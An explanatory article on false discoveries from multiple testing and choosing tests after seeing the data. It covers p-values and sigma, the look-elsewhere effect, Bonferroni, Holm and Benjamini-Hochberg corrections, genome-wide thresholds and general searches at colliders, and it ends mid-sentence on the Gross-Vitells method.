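# False discoveries from testing many hypotheses on shared data, and the significance threshold in particle physics

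## What a false discovery is and why many tests produce them

A false discovery is a result that a researcher declares significant when there is no real effect. Any test that has to allow for chance will sometimes produce one. False discoveries become more common when researchers test many hypotheses on the same data, and even more common when they choose what to test or report after seeing the data. Statisticians call the first problem multiple testing and study the second under the names selective inference and post-selection inference. Both problems arise wherever data are plentiful and testing another hypothesis takes little effort, including in genome scans, brain imaging, clinical trials with many patient groups, collider experiments, and recently the work of AI agents (language models that write and run their own analyses).

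The best-known safeguard against false discoveries is the rule in particle physics that a new particle can be claimed only at "five sigma", a level that chance alone reaches about once in 3.5 million tries. Much of medicine and psychology has used a threshold of one in 20. Whether either threshold is strict enough depends on how many tests were run and how plausible the hypotheses were to begin with.

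### The null hypothesis, the p-value and sigma

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no new effect and the data reflect only known effects and chance. In a search for a particle, the null hypothesis is that established physics (the "background") accounts for every event in the detector. The researcher chooses a quantity that grows as the data depart from the null hypothesis, such as the height of a bump above the expected curve. The p-value is the probability of getting a value at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

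*Five sigma revisited* (Lyons, 2023) gives the example of someone who bets on heads in ten tosses of a fair coin and loses eight times. The p-value is the chance of losing at least eight times, which is 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences, or 5.5%, just above the usual threshold of 5%.

The researcher fixes the threshold, written α, beforehand. *Statistics* (2024), a chapter of the Particle Data Group's reference work for physicists, states that if the null hypothesis is true and the data are continuous, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It therefore falls below α with probability α, so a test at α = 0.05 raises a false alarm one time in 20 when the null hypothesis is true.

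The opposite mistake is to miss a real effect. A test's power is the probability that it detects such an effect, and it rises with the size of the effect and the amount of data.

Very small p-values are awkward to read, so physicists convert them into sigma, the number of standard deviations above the mean of a normal curve at which the upper tail has area p. The conversion is one-sided when only an excess would count as a signal. If a deficit would count too, the researcher adds the lower tail, which doubles the p-value, so two-sided five sigma is about 1 in 1.7 million. People who compare figures across fields overlook this factor of two fairly often.

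| Sigma | One-sided p-value | About 1 in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0228 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 741 |
| 4 | 0.0000317 | 31,600 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 billion |
| 7 | 1.28 × 10⁻¹² | 780 billion |

Each additional sigma makes a chance result rarer by a larger factor. Going from two to three sigma makes it 17 times rarer, and going from five to six makes it 290 times rarer. (A one-sided threshold of 0.05 corresponds to only 1.64 sigma.) Lyons likens five sigma to guessing 22 coin tosses in a row, and adds that statisticians think it crazy to trust probability distributions so far into their tails. The conversion between sigma and p-value is exact, but a p-value of 10⁻⁹ is only as accurate as the model of chance used to calculate it.

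A stricter threshold also reduces a test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real signal. A signal that produces a three-sigma excess on average, with normally distributed scatter of one sigma, clears a two-sigma threshold 84% of the time and a five-sigma threshold about 2% of the time. Recovering the lost power without loosening the threshold requires more data or a better measurement.

### What a p-value is not

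A p-value is the probability of getting data like those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Most people want the probability that the null hypothesis is true given the data, and a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that this probability is 1%. The two probabilities can be very different. In Lyons's illustration, perhaps 60% of murderers eat toast for breakfast, but the chance that a given toast-eater is a murderer is about one in a million.

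The American Statistical Association considered this confusion common enough to address in its six principles on p-values, issued in 2016. One principle, as listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), is that a p-value is neither the probability that the hypothesis is true nor the probability that chance alone produced the data. Experts still make this mistake. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), an article about misleading p-values, opens by defining one as the probability "that a perceived result is actually the result of random variation". Chekanov and Weik (2026), in *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data*, describe five sigma as a 1 in 3.5 million probability that "the observed signal arises from a fluctuation of the known background". But a p-value is calculated by assuming that chance alone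 is at work, and gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. When physicists announced the Higgs boson, Kyle Cranmer, a member of one of the two teams, complained in Scientific American's *5 Sigma What's That?* that people wanted a plain probability that the particle exists, but "there's no way to remove the conditional".

The probability that a discovery is false depends on the p-value, the power of the test, and how plausible the hypothesis was before the test.

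### At least one false positive among many tests

Suppose first that nothing is there to find. A single test at threshold α stays quiet with probability 1 − α. If N tests are independent, all of them stay quiet with probability (1 − α)^N, and so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − α)^N

For N = 20 and α = 0.05, the chance of no "significant" results is 0.95^20 = 0.36, so the chance of at least one is 64%. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) introduces the problem with an XKCD cartoon that has the same set-up. Scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne, and one colour passes.

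At a threshold of 0.05, 14 independent tests are enough to make at least one false positive more likely than not. At three sigma it takes 514 tests, and at five sigma about 2.4 million.

The formula assumes the tests are independent, but real tests often overlap. Twenty copies of the same test have a 5% chance of producing at least one false positive, not the 64% the formula gives. However much the tests overlap, the expected number of false positives is still N × α, which is one here, and the chance of at least one can never exceed N × α. The standard corrections for multiple tests build on that bound.

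Counting N is harder, because people run tests without noticing. Anyone who scans a histogram with 100 bins for a bump is running 100 tests. Roger Barlow's *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) shows such a histogram made from random, flat data, in which it is easy to see several peaks although none are real. If the 100 bins are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 1% is 63%, and that is for only one of the plots physicists make during a search.

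### The share of significant results that are false

In most fields some of the hypotheses tested are true, and a reader who sees a significant result wants to know how likely it is to be false. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this calculation famous, though it was not new.

Let a share π of the tested hypotheses be true. A true one passes with a probability equal to the power, and a false one passes with probability α. Out of M hypotheses, M × π × power true results appear alongside M × (1 − π) × α false ones. The false share is then

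α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π]

When researchers test 1,000 hypotheses at a threshold of 0.05 with 80% power, the share of significant results that are false depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. If 10% are true, the tests detect 80 of the 100 true effects and produce 45 false alarms among the other 900, so 36% of the 125 significant results are false. If only 1% are true, the same tests detect 8 of the 10 true effects and produce about 50 false alarms, so 86% of the significant results are false.

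M has dropped out of the formula, so testing a million hypotheses instead of a thousand does not by itself raise the false share. It increases the numbers of false and true results together. The usual problem in a wide search is that π falls, because researchers test the promising ideas first and then move on to less likely ones, or test everything without selection.

| Share of hypotheses true | α = 0.05, power 80% | α = 0.05, power 20% | Three sigma, power 80% |
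|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% false | 20% false | 0.2% false |
| 10% | 36% false | 69% false | 1.5% false |
| 1% | 86% false | 96% false | 14% false |
| 0.1% | 98% false | 99.6% false | 63% false |

The right-hand column assumes that the researchers gathered enough data to keep their power at 80% despite the tighter threshold. The middle column shows the small-study case. Low power increases the share of findings that are false, though people tend to think of it as a reason for missing real effects.

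Ioannidis uses the odds R = π/(1 − π) to show that a significant finding is more likely true than false only if power × R exceeds α. In his example, researchers scan 100,000 genetic variants for links with schizophrenia, of which perhaps ten are real. With 60% power and α = 0.05, the scan picks up six real variants and about 5,000 spurious ones, so a variant with a p-value just under the threshold has about a 0.1% chance of being real. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 166 gene–disease associations that researchers had studied at least three times, of which only six replicated consistently. An underpowered repeat can miss a real association, so the survey doesn't directly measure the share of false findings, but it suggests that many were false.

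The formula is less controversial than the title. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a comment that reuses the title, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect. They object that the proof is partly circular, because the model limits how much evidence any study can supply. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply with the same title, answered that the equations accept any p-value as the threshold, and that almost half the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Both sides have a point. Treating p = 0.04 and p = 0.000001 alike discards evidence, and "most" depends on values of π that nobody has measured. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* recounts that other critics have called the model's assumptions pessimistic. The model also sorts hypotheses into true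 and false, which suits a particle that exists or doesn't better than it suits a diet that might change a risk by half a percent.

### Choosing the test after seeing the data

Everything so far assumes that researchers fix their tests in advance and report them all. To account for cases where they don't, Ioannidis adds a term u, the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but are reported as findings because of selective reporting or adjustments made during the research. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, setting u to 0.1 raises the number of true findings from 80 to 82 and the number of false ones from 45 to about 130. The false share rises from 36% to 61%.

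A stricter threshold does little to reduce the false findings caused by bias. At five sigma, with power still at 80%, chance produces almost no false findings, but the 90 caused by bias remain, so 52% of findings are false. That figure is probably too high, since u is likely to fall as the threshold tightens. Dropping one outlier may be enough to move a p-value from 0.08 to 0.04, but moving it to 3 × 10⁻⁷ takes much larger changes.

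The statistician David Freedman showed in 1983 how strong the effect can be even when researchers act in good faith. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers and treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as possible explanations. Because the numbers were random, none of the 50 had any real relationship to the outcome. He fitted a regression on all 50, kept the variables with p-values below 0.25, and fitted a second regression on those variables using the same 100 rows. Many scientists have done something similar to simplify a model.

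Freedman ran this simulation ten times, and Alexej (2017), in the blog post *Freedman's paradox*, ran it 1,000 times. The p-value for the model as a whole averaged 0.50 in the first regression, as it should on noise, and 0.011 in the second, which used only the variables that passed the screen. About a quarter of the noise variables, 12 or 13 of them, pass by chance. The same number of columns chosen beforehand would have accounted for about 12.5% of the variation in the outcome, but the screened ones accounted for 31%. The textbook test gives a low p-value because its formula doesn't account for the selection of these columns from 50. When the same variables are fitted to 100 new rows, the average p-value returns to about 0.5. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, stress that having about as many variables as data points makes the problem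 this severe.

Freedman's analyst at least carries out two visible steps. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the same inflation can occur when an analyst runs a single test. They distinguish four procedures:

1. There is only one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
2. Several tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
3. The researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data looked different.
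4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best, which is what people mean by "fishing" or "p-hacking".

Researchers accused of fishing truthfully reply that they ran one test, and conclude from this that they followed the second procedure. Gelman and Loken think most of them followed the third.

A single test can have the error rate of several if the analyst chooses it after seeing the data. Suppose an analyst plots a result separately for men and women, sees a larger gap among men, and tests only the men, at 0.05. With different data, the analyst would have tested the women. If there is no effect in either group, the larger gap is significant with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, nearly double the stated rate, although only one test is reported. Real studies involve many such choices, such as whom to exclude, how to group the answers, and which interaction to look at.

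A p-value is a statement about data that never arose, so Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who reports one has to say how they would have analyzed those data. They concede that it sounds paradoxical to fault researchers for what they would have done if the data had been different. Their best evidence is two studies published in the same psychology journal in the same year. Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink, comparing days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Kristina Durante and colleagues studied voting, comparing days 7–14 with days 17–25 and leaving out the rest. The first study reported an overall effect, the second a difference between single and married women. Both sets of choices were defensible, and both produced significant results. Beall and Tracy protested that they had set out to test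 one specific hypothesis, which Gelman and Loken accept. But "fertile women wear more red" could be tested using red alone, pink alone or both, in students or in older women, and each version is a separate statistical test.

As Gelman and Loken note, none of this proves the findings false. They add that forking matters little when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise, but it can matter enormously in small, noisy studies. The American Scientist version of their essay describes a study by three psychologists, Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl, who found a large and significant effect: political extremists saw shades of grey more starkly as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a new sample, with the analysis fixed in advance. Based on their first estimate, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but its p-value was 0.59.

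### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

Nosek's group followed the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis that the statistician John Tukey made standard in the 1970s. In exploratory analysis, researchers look for hypotheses by examining the data in whatever way seems promising. In confirmatory analysis, they fix a hypothesis and a method beforehand, then test them on data that played no part in suggesting either. Tukey thought science needed both. A p-value has its textbook meaning only in confirmatory work, or when the calculation explicitly accounts for how the hypothesis and method were selected.

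Gelman and Loken would class the studies they criticise as exploratory, even though those studies report significant p-values. This classification affects how far to believe their results. Ioannidis estimates, allowing for bias, that a positive finding from a good randomised trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had even odds of working. For a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology, with one true relationship for every ten false ones, the figure is about 20%.

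Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, treat regression screening, subgroup analysis in trials, and searches for active brain regions and for bumps in particle data as one problem, in which researchers use the same data to select the test and to perform it. The same remedies apply in each case: splitting the data, restricting how freely the test can be selected, or calculating the p-value conditional on the selection.

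Where new data are slow to arrive, researchers can at least limit their freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results. Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data. Physicists use a variant called blind analysis, in which they settle every correction and selection while the result is still hidden from them. Lyons recalls a group that claimed in 1979 to have seen free quarks, because several small levitated spheres seemed to carry electric charges in multiples of one third. Luis Alvarez noticed that the raw readings needed sizeable corrections and suggested that the group analyse its future data blind, after which it published nothing further on the subject.

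## Counting the tests and correcting for a known list

If researchers fix their tests in advance, correcting for the number of tests is mostly arithmetic. Deciding which tests to count is harder. A physicist who finds a bump in one plot may have looked only at that plot, while colleagues on the same experiment looked at hundreds of others, and researchers can't tell from the data whether to count those plots too.

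### Which tests to count

An excess that could have appeared in many places looks more significant than it is. Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Grosso and colleagues point out that "elsewhere" can mean different things. It can mean other positions in the same distribution, such as other masses in the plot where a bump appeared. It can also include several analyses, such as searches for the same particle in different decays, or every analysis at a laboratory.

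The choice of which tests to count makes a large difference. Suppose a student finds a four-sigma excess. The probability that chance alone produces an excess at least this large at any one place, called the local p-value, is about 1 in 31,600. If the student's plot has 50 independent places for a bump, the probability of such an excess somewhere in the plot, called the global p-value for the plot, is 0.16%, or about three sigma. The head of a programme of 20 such searches counts 1,000 places and gets 3%. A laboratory director responsible for 500 such searches counts 25,000 places and gets 55%, so an excess this large is more likely than not even if there is no new particle to find.

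All three calculations are correct and use the same data, but they differ in scope. A global p-value is therefore incomplete without a stated scope, and Grosso and colleagues recommend that every analysis report what it scanned and why. By convention, physicists correct only for the range that the published analysis covers, because other groups can reproduce that calculation. Nobody formally corrects for a laboratory's whole output. Physicists assume that each analysis has its own motivation, and they rely on the strict five-sigma threshold to compensate for the tests left uncorrected.

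Even within a single plot, how much of the range to count can be a matter of judgment. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) found the Higgs boson, experiments at an earlier collider had excluded masses below 114.4 GeV with 95% confidence. Leaving those masses out of the LHC search would have made the correction smaller. Grosso and colleagues prefer to include them, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there. This suggests counting a test if the researchers would have reported a striking result from it.

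Some searches involve fewer tests than they seem to. If a theory predicts how often a particle decays into each of several channels, physicists can fit all the channels together with one signal strength, which counts as a single test. If the decay rates are unknown, they have to correct for the number of channels or for the extra free parameters in the fit.

Ruling out a particle also needs no correction. At each mass, physicists test the hypothesis that the particle is there. A particle has only one mass, so at most one of these hypotheses is true and could be rejected by mistake. Grosso and colleagues cite a proof by Richard Lockhart that the correction never exceeds the number of tested hypotheses that can be true at the same time.

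Choudalakis, in *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BumpHunter*, writes that there is no unique answer to which tests to include. A longer list covers more ways in which the data could depart from the null hypothesis, but each test then needs a larger signal to pass. The required significance rises slowly with the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, a one-sided test needs 1.6 sigma if it is the only one, 3.3 if it is one of 100, 4.4 if one of 10,000, and 5.3 if one of a million. When it is unclear whether a test should be counted, it is usually better to count it.

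### Why overlapping tests count as fewer

Most real lists of tests are neither fully independent nor copies of a single test. For these, Choudalakis defines an effective number of tests. Let P be the probability, if every null hypothesis is true, that at least one test on the list gives a p-value of α or less. The effective number is

Ñ = log(1 − P) / log(1 − α)

The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would have the same chance of at least one false alarm as the N tests actually run. It ranges from 1, if all the tests always agree, to N, if they are independent.

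Researchers can seldom calculate P from theory, so physicists estimate it with pseudo-experiments, which are simulated datasets that contain no new effect:

1. Simulate a dataset.
2. Run every test on the list and keep the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the share of simulated datasets whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the one in the real data.

That share is the global p-value. The method accounts for the overlap between tests, provided the simulation reproduces the correlations in the real data. The researchers still have to list their tests, but they no longer need to work out how many independent tests the list amounts to.

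The ATLAS collaboration, which runs a general-purpose detector at the LHC, describes such a calculation in *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* (2018). Its physicists sorted collisions into 686 classes and searched hundreds of thousands of overlapping energy ranges for discrepancies. When they scanned one of their two quantities, about 15% of pseudo-experiments had a p-value below 10⁻⁴ in at least one class. By the formula above, the scan amounted to about 1,600 independent tests. This is far fewer than the number of ranges, largely because the ranges overlap, but also because many have so few expected events that chance seldom produces a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

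An effective number of tests applies only at the threshold where it was measured. If the test statistics follow a joint normal distribution, partly correlated tests behave more like independent ones as the threshold tightens. An effective number measured at a p-value threshold of 0.05 can therefore be too small for a claim at five sigma.

### Five correction procedures

Researchers with a fixed list of N p-values can choose from five standard procedures. Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false discovery. Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the results declared significant.

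Under the Bonferroni correction, a result is significant if its p-value is at most α/N, where N is the number of tests. The expected number of false discoveries is then at most α, so the chance of at least one, called the family-wise error rate, is also at most α. This holds however the tests are correlated, but the correction is stricter than necessary when they overlap heavily.

The Šidák correction works the same way but uses the threshold 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N), which is exact if the tests are independent and all the null hypotheses are true. With six tests at α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.00851, only slightly higher than Bonferroni's 0.00833. Grosso and colleagues advise using it only where independence can be justified.

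Sture Holm published a better alternative to Bonferroni in 1979. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), the next with α/(N − 2), and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and declares all the earlier ones significant. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, again under any correlation, and never yields fewer significant results.

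To see why, suppose N₀ of the null hypotheses are true, and consider the first false discovery on the sorted list. Every result before it is a real effect, so at most N − N₀ results come before it, and its threshold is at most α/N₀. A false discovery can therefore occur only if at least one of the N₀ true null hypotheses has a p-value of α/N₀ or less, which happens with probability at most α. Holm's procedure needs no assumptions beyond Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

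The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also starts by sorting the p-values. It then finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most k × α/N, and declares the k smallest p-values significant. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α if the tests are independent or have a particular form of positive dependence. Grosso and colleagues expect this form of dependence between neighbouring genetic variants and between overlapping signal shapes in particle physics.

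The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure gives the same guarantee under any dependence between the tests. It follows the same steps after dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. That sum is 2.9 for 10 tests, 7.5 for 1,000 and 14.4 for a million, so the procedure has considerably less power.

The table applies four of the procedures to ten invented p-values, with α = 0.05. The last four columns give the threshold at each rank.

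| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0031 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0054 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0270 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0290 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
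| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.2100 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.4800 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.8300 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |
| Number declared significant | | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Seven of the p-values are below 0.05. Under Bonferroni, only 0.0004 and 0.0031 are below 0.005, so two results survive.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts at the bottom of the table and works up. The p-values at ranks 10, 9, 8 and 7 all exceed their thresholds, but the one at rank 6 is 0.0290, below its threshold of 0.0300. The six smallest p-values are therefore significant, including the one at rank 5, even though 0.0270 exceeds its own threshold of 0.0250. Ten true null hypotheses would produce an average of about 0.29 p-values of 0.029 or less. Six results passed that cut-off, so the estimated share of false discoveries among them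 is 0.29/6, or 4.8%. The procedure uses the loosest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below 5%.

A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over repeated experiments, so a particular list may contain a higher proportion of false discoveries, or none. The rate also describes the list as a whole. The result at rank 6 is more doubtful than the one at rank 1, and if a researcher picks out only the most surprising results, the 5% rate is not guaranteed to hold for them.

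Researchers can also manipulate the rate by adding effects already known to be real. If they add ten such effects, all with tiny p-values, the result with p = 0.0410 moves to rank 17 of 20, where its threshold is 0.0425. It becomes significant although its own evidence has not changed.

### Discovery claims and leads

The right error rate to control depends on how much harm a false discovery would do. If physicists are about to announce a new particle, even one mistake is serious, so they should control the family-wise error rate. If they are choosing which anomalies to study further, a false lead only wastes the time spent on it, and they can accept a few to avoid missing real effects. Physicists already reason this way early in an analysis. Software that identifies the debris of bottom quarks also selects some other debris by mistake, and they measure this contamination and correct for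 it later.

Grosso and colleagues simulated this choice for a search over 50 classes of collision event. They put a signal from the same new particle in ten classes and left the other 40 with background only. The signals had expected strengths of 2.5 to 4.5 sigma before any correction. Within each class, they first corrected the p-value for the scan over possible masses. They then applied each procedure at α = 0.05 and repeated the simulation 3,000 times.

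| Procedure | Runs with at least one false lead | Average false share of selected classes | Average signals found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85% | 20% | 7.0 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 22% | 4.1% | 4.9 |
| Bonferroni | 4.3% | 1.1% | 3.4 |

Switching from Bonferroni to Benjamini-Hochberg gains 1.5 real signals per run and adds about 0.2 false leads, or roughly seven additional signals for each additional false lead. Dropping the correction gains another 2.1 signals but adds nearly two more false leads. Benjamini-Hochberg is the best of the three for choosing leads here, but it would be a poor basis for announcing discoveries, since more than a fifth of runs using it include at least one false lead.

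Using Benjamini-Hochberg instead of Bonferroni raises the detection rate most, in relative terms, for the weakest signals. Benjamini-Hochberg selects a class with a 2.5-sigma signal in 15% of runs, compared with 7% for Bonferroni. Both procedures usually miss signals this weak, and Bonferroni misses a third of signals even at 4.5 sigma.

Benjamini-Hochberg has an advantage only when there are several real effects, because each small p-value loosens the threshold for the next. If there are no real effects, every discovery is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The simulation also treats the classes as independent. In a real search, a detector error can move a collision into a neighbouring class, which creates negative correlations that the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee does not cover.

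### The genome-wide threshold

Geneticists adopted a Bonferroni-style threshold for searches across the whole genome. A genome-wide association study tests a million or more positions where people's DNA commonly differs, looking for variants that are more frequent in people with a disease. The usual threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by one million. Many studies test far more than a million variants, but neighbouring variants usually pass together from parent to child, so their test results are correlated. Geneticists estimated that common variants in people of European ancestry amount to about a million independent tests, and they use the same threshold however many variants a study includes. For a two-sided test, this threshold corresponds to about 5.5 sigma, slightly stricter than the five-sigma rule in particle physics.

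In the earlier candidate-gene studies, researchers chose a few genes on biological grounds and often tested them at 0.05 in a few hundred people. The survey in which only six of 166 gene–disease associations were consistently replicated dates from that period. Each team could say it had tested only a handful of variants, but researchers across the field were testing thousands, and journals mostly published the significant results.

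In Ioannidis's schizophrenia example, a threshold of 0.05 yields about 5,000 spurious variants and six real ones. At 5 × 10⁻⁸ with the same 60% power, the scan still finds the six real variants, but the expected number of spurious ones falls to 0.005. Keeping the power at 60% takes between six and seven times as many participants, which is one reason geneticists formed large consortia and pooled their data.

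Associations that pass the genome-wide threshold have replicated far more reliably than candidate-gene findings. In 2012 Orestis Panagiotou and John Ioannidis followed up 26 associations that narrowly missed it, with p-values between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. When they added data from later studies, 19 of the 26 passed the threshold. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 well-known candidate genes for depression in samples of up to 443,000 people and found that, as a group, they were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

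The threshold was only part of the reason for the improvement. Larger samples, better quality control and routine replication in separate groups of people came in at about the same time. But with a threshold of 0.05, tens of thousands of false associations would have far outnumbered the real ones.

### General searches at colliders

Most collider searches look for a particular kind of particle, but a general search looks for any departure from the Standard Model, the established theory of particles. Software sorts collisions into classes, often called final states, by what they produced, such as two muons and a jet (a narrow spray of particles). It then compares each class with a simulation.

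Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Global Search for New Physics with 2.0/fb at CDF*, applied this method to more than four million collisions from the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago. The most discrepant of the 399 final states had 690 events where the simulation predicted 818, a difference of 4.3 sigma. The one-sided p-value for 4.3 sigma is 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying it by 399 gives 0.0034, or 2.7 sigma, which was not enough to count as significant.

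Another part of the search looked for an excess of high-energy events. The four most discrepant final states all contained a rare combination, an electron and a muon with the same electric charge. Aaltonen and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and they wrote that its significance was therefore hard to estimate. They had decided beforehand to consider only the most discrepant final state. Chance produced a more extreme result in 8% of pseudo-experiments. This was above the 0.1% limit they had set for pursuing an excess, so they did not pursue it.

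ATLAS designed its general search to find leads. Its physicists limited the scan to two quantities per class because each extra quantity would have added chance deviations. A deviation would become a lead if fewer than 5% of pseudo-experiments contained one at least as large. With about 1,600 effective tests, that requires a p-value below roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵. The smallest p-value in the 2015 data was 0.0027, so the search produced no leads.

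A search may find nothing because it is too insensitive. To check this, the ATLAS physicists removed a known process, the joint production of a W and a Z boson, from their prediction and searched again as if it were undiscovered. The search flagged the process in about 80% of pseudo-experiments and also in the real data. So the search could still detect a signal of that size after the correction for many tests.

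The CMS collaboration, which runs the other large general-purpose detector at the LHC, reports a similar search in *MUSiC* (2020), using collisions from 2016 with at least one electron or muon. *Search for new phenomena in leptonic final states at CMS* (2021) lists 498 classes defined by the exact particles that appear, 571 that also allow any additional particles, and 530 that allow only additional jets. The same collision can belong to many of these classes, so the number of classes greatly overstates the number of independent tests. CMS therefore uses two layers of pseudo-experiments. The first corrects each distribution for the scan within it, and the second measures how often any distribution would then give a p-value as small as the smallest one observed. CMS found no significant deviations.

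These corrections account only for chance, and they depend on an accurate simulation. The Tevatron physicists also compared the shapes of 19,650 distributions, and 555 still differed from the simulation by more than three sigma after correction. They attributed most of these differences to poor modelling of low-energy jets. A scan of 5,036 mass variables found a bump at 5.7 sigma. After correction it was 4.1 sigma, still above their threshold for considering new physics, but they attributed it to the same modelling problem.

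For this reason, the ATLAS plan has two further steps for any lead. Physicists first re-estimate the background using control data, which can make a spurious excess disappear. If the excess remains, they test that region on a new dataset of similar or larger size. They are then running only one or a few tests, so they need little or no correction for the hundreds of thousands of ranges in the original search.

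## Correcting for a search across a range of values

The corrections for a known list start from the number of tests, N. A search for a particle of unknown mass has no obvious N, because the mass can take any value in a continuous range, and an excess at 125.0 GeV is nearly the same excess as one at 125.1 GeV. Applying Bonferroni to a thousand masses in that range would be far too strict, because neighbouring tests overlap so heavily. Physicists instead measure how quickly the test result changes as the assumed mass changes, and use that to work out how often chance alone would produce a large excess somewhere in the range.

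### A bump at an unknown mass

Most heavy particles decay before they reach the detector. Physicists measure the energies and directions of the decay products and calculate the mass that a single parent particle would have had. Over many collisions, the background gives a smooth spectrum of these masses, and a new particle adds a bump at its own mass. The bump has some width, usually because the detector's measurements are imprecise.

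To test one particular mass m, physicists fit the spectrum twice, once with background only and once with an added bump at m, whose height the fit can adjust. They compare the two fits by their likelihoods, L, meaning the probability that each fitted model gives to the observed data:

q(m) = −2 ln [L / L(background plus best-fitting bump at m)]

A large q(m) means the bump improves the fit a lot. If the best fit is a dip instead of a bump, physicists set q(m) to zero, because only an excess would count as a signal.

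If they choose m in advance and have plenty of data, a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks gives the distribution of q(m) under the null hypothesis. The local significance is then the square root of q(m), so q = 9 is three sigma and q = 25 is five sigma.

When the mass is unknown, physicists calculate q(m) across the whole range and keep the largest value. Wilks' theorem does not apply to this maximum because the theorem assumes that every parameter in the fit still has a meaning when the null hypothesis is true, and the mass has no meaning if there is no particle. If the height of the bump is zero, the model predicts the same spectrum for every m, and the best-fitting mass is just the location of the largest random fluctuation. Statisticians call the mass a nuisance parameter that is present only under the alternative hypothesis.

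The statistician Robert Davies worked out the theory of such tests in 1977 and 1987. As Grosso and colleagues recount, one of his examples was a regression whose slope might change at an unknown point. A test that ignored the search for that point had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% but an actual rate of 20.8%.

Pseudo-experiments avoid the problem, just as they do for a list of overlapping tests. Choudalakis describes the BumpHunter algorithm, which applies them to the most significant bump in a spectrum. But checking a five-sigma claim this way takes about ten million simulated spectra, each scanned in full.

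### Davies' bound and the Gross-Vitells method

Davies found a shortcut. Plotted against m, q(m) is a wiggly curve. Draw a horizontal line at height c, and call each place where the curve rises through the line an upcrossing. If the highest point of the curve is above c, then either the curve was already above the line at the left-hand edge of the range, or it rose through the line at least once. The probability of starting above the line is the local p-value. The probability of at least one upcrossing cannot exceed the expected number of upcrossings, ⟨N(c)⟩. Adding the two gives Davies' bound:

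p(global) ≤ p(local) + ⟨N(c)⟩

The bound is almost exact for a high line because a curve rarely rises above it more than once, so the expected number of upcrossings nearly equals the probability of at least one. *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor* (2022) reports that this becomes a good approximation at about three sigma.

Counting upcrossings of a high line would still take millions of simulations because they are so rare. But Davies' theory also gives the rate at which they become rarer as the line rises. Under the null hypothesis, the fitted signal divided by its uncertainty, z, is normally distributed and varies smoothly with m. The probability that z is near a given height is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and the steepness of its curve does not depend on that height. Since q = z², the expected number of upcrossings of a line at height c falls as e^(−c/2).

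Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, turned this into a method that physicists now use routinely:

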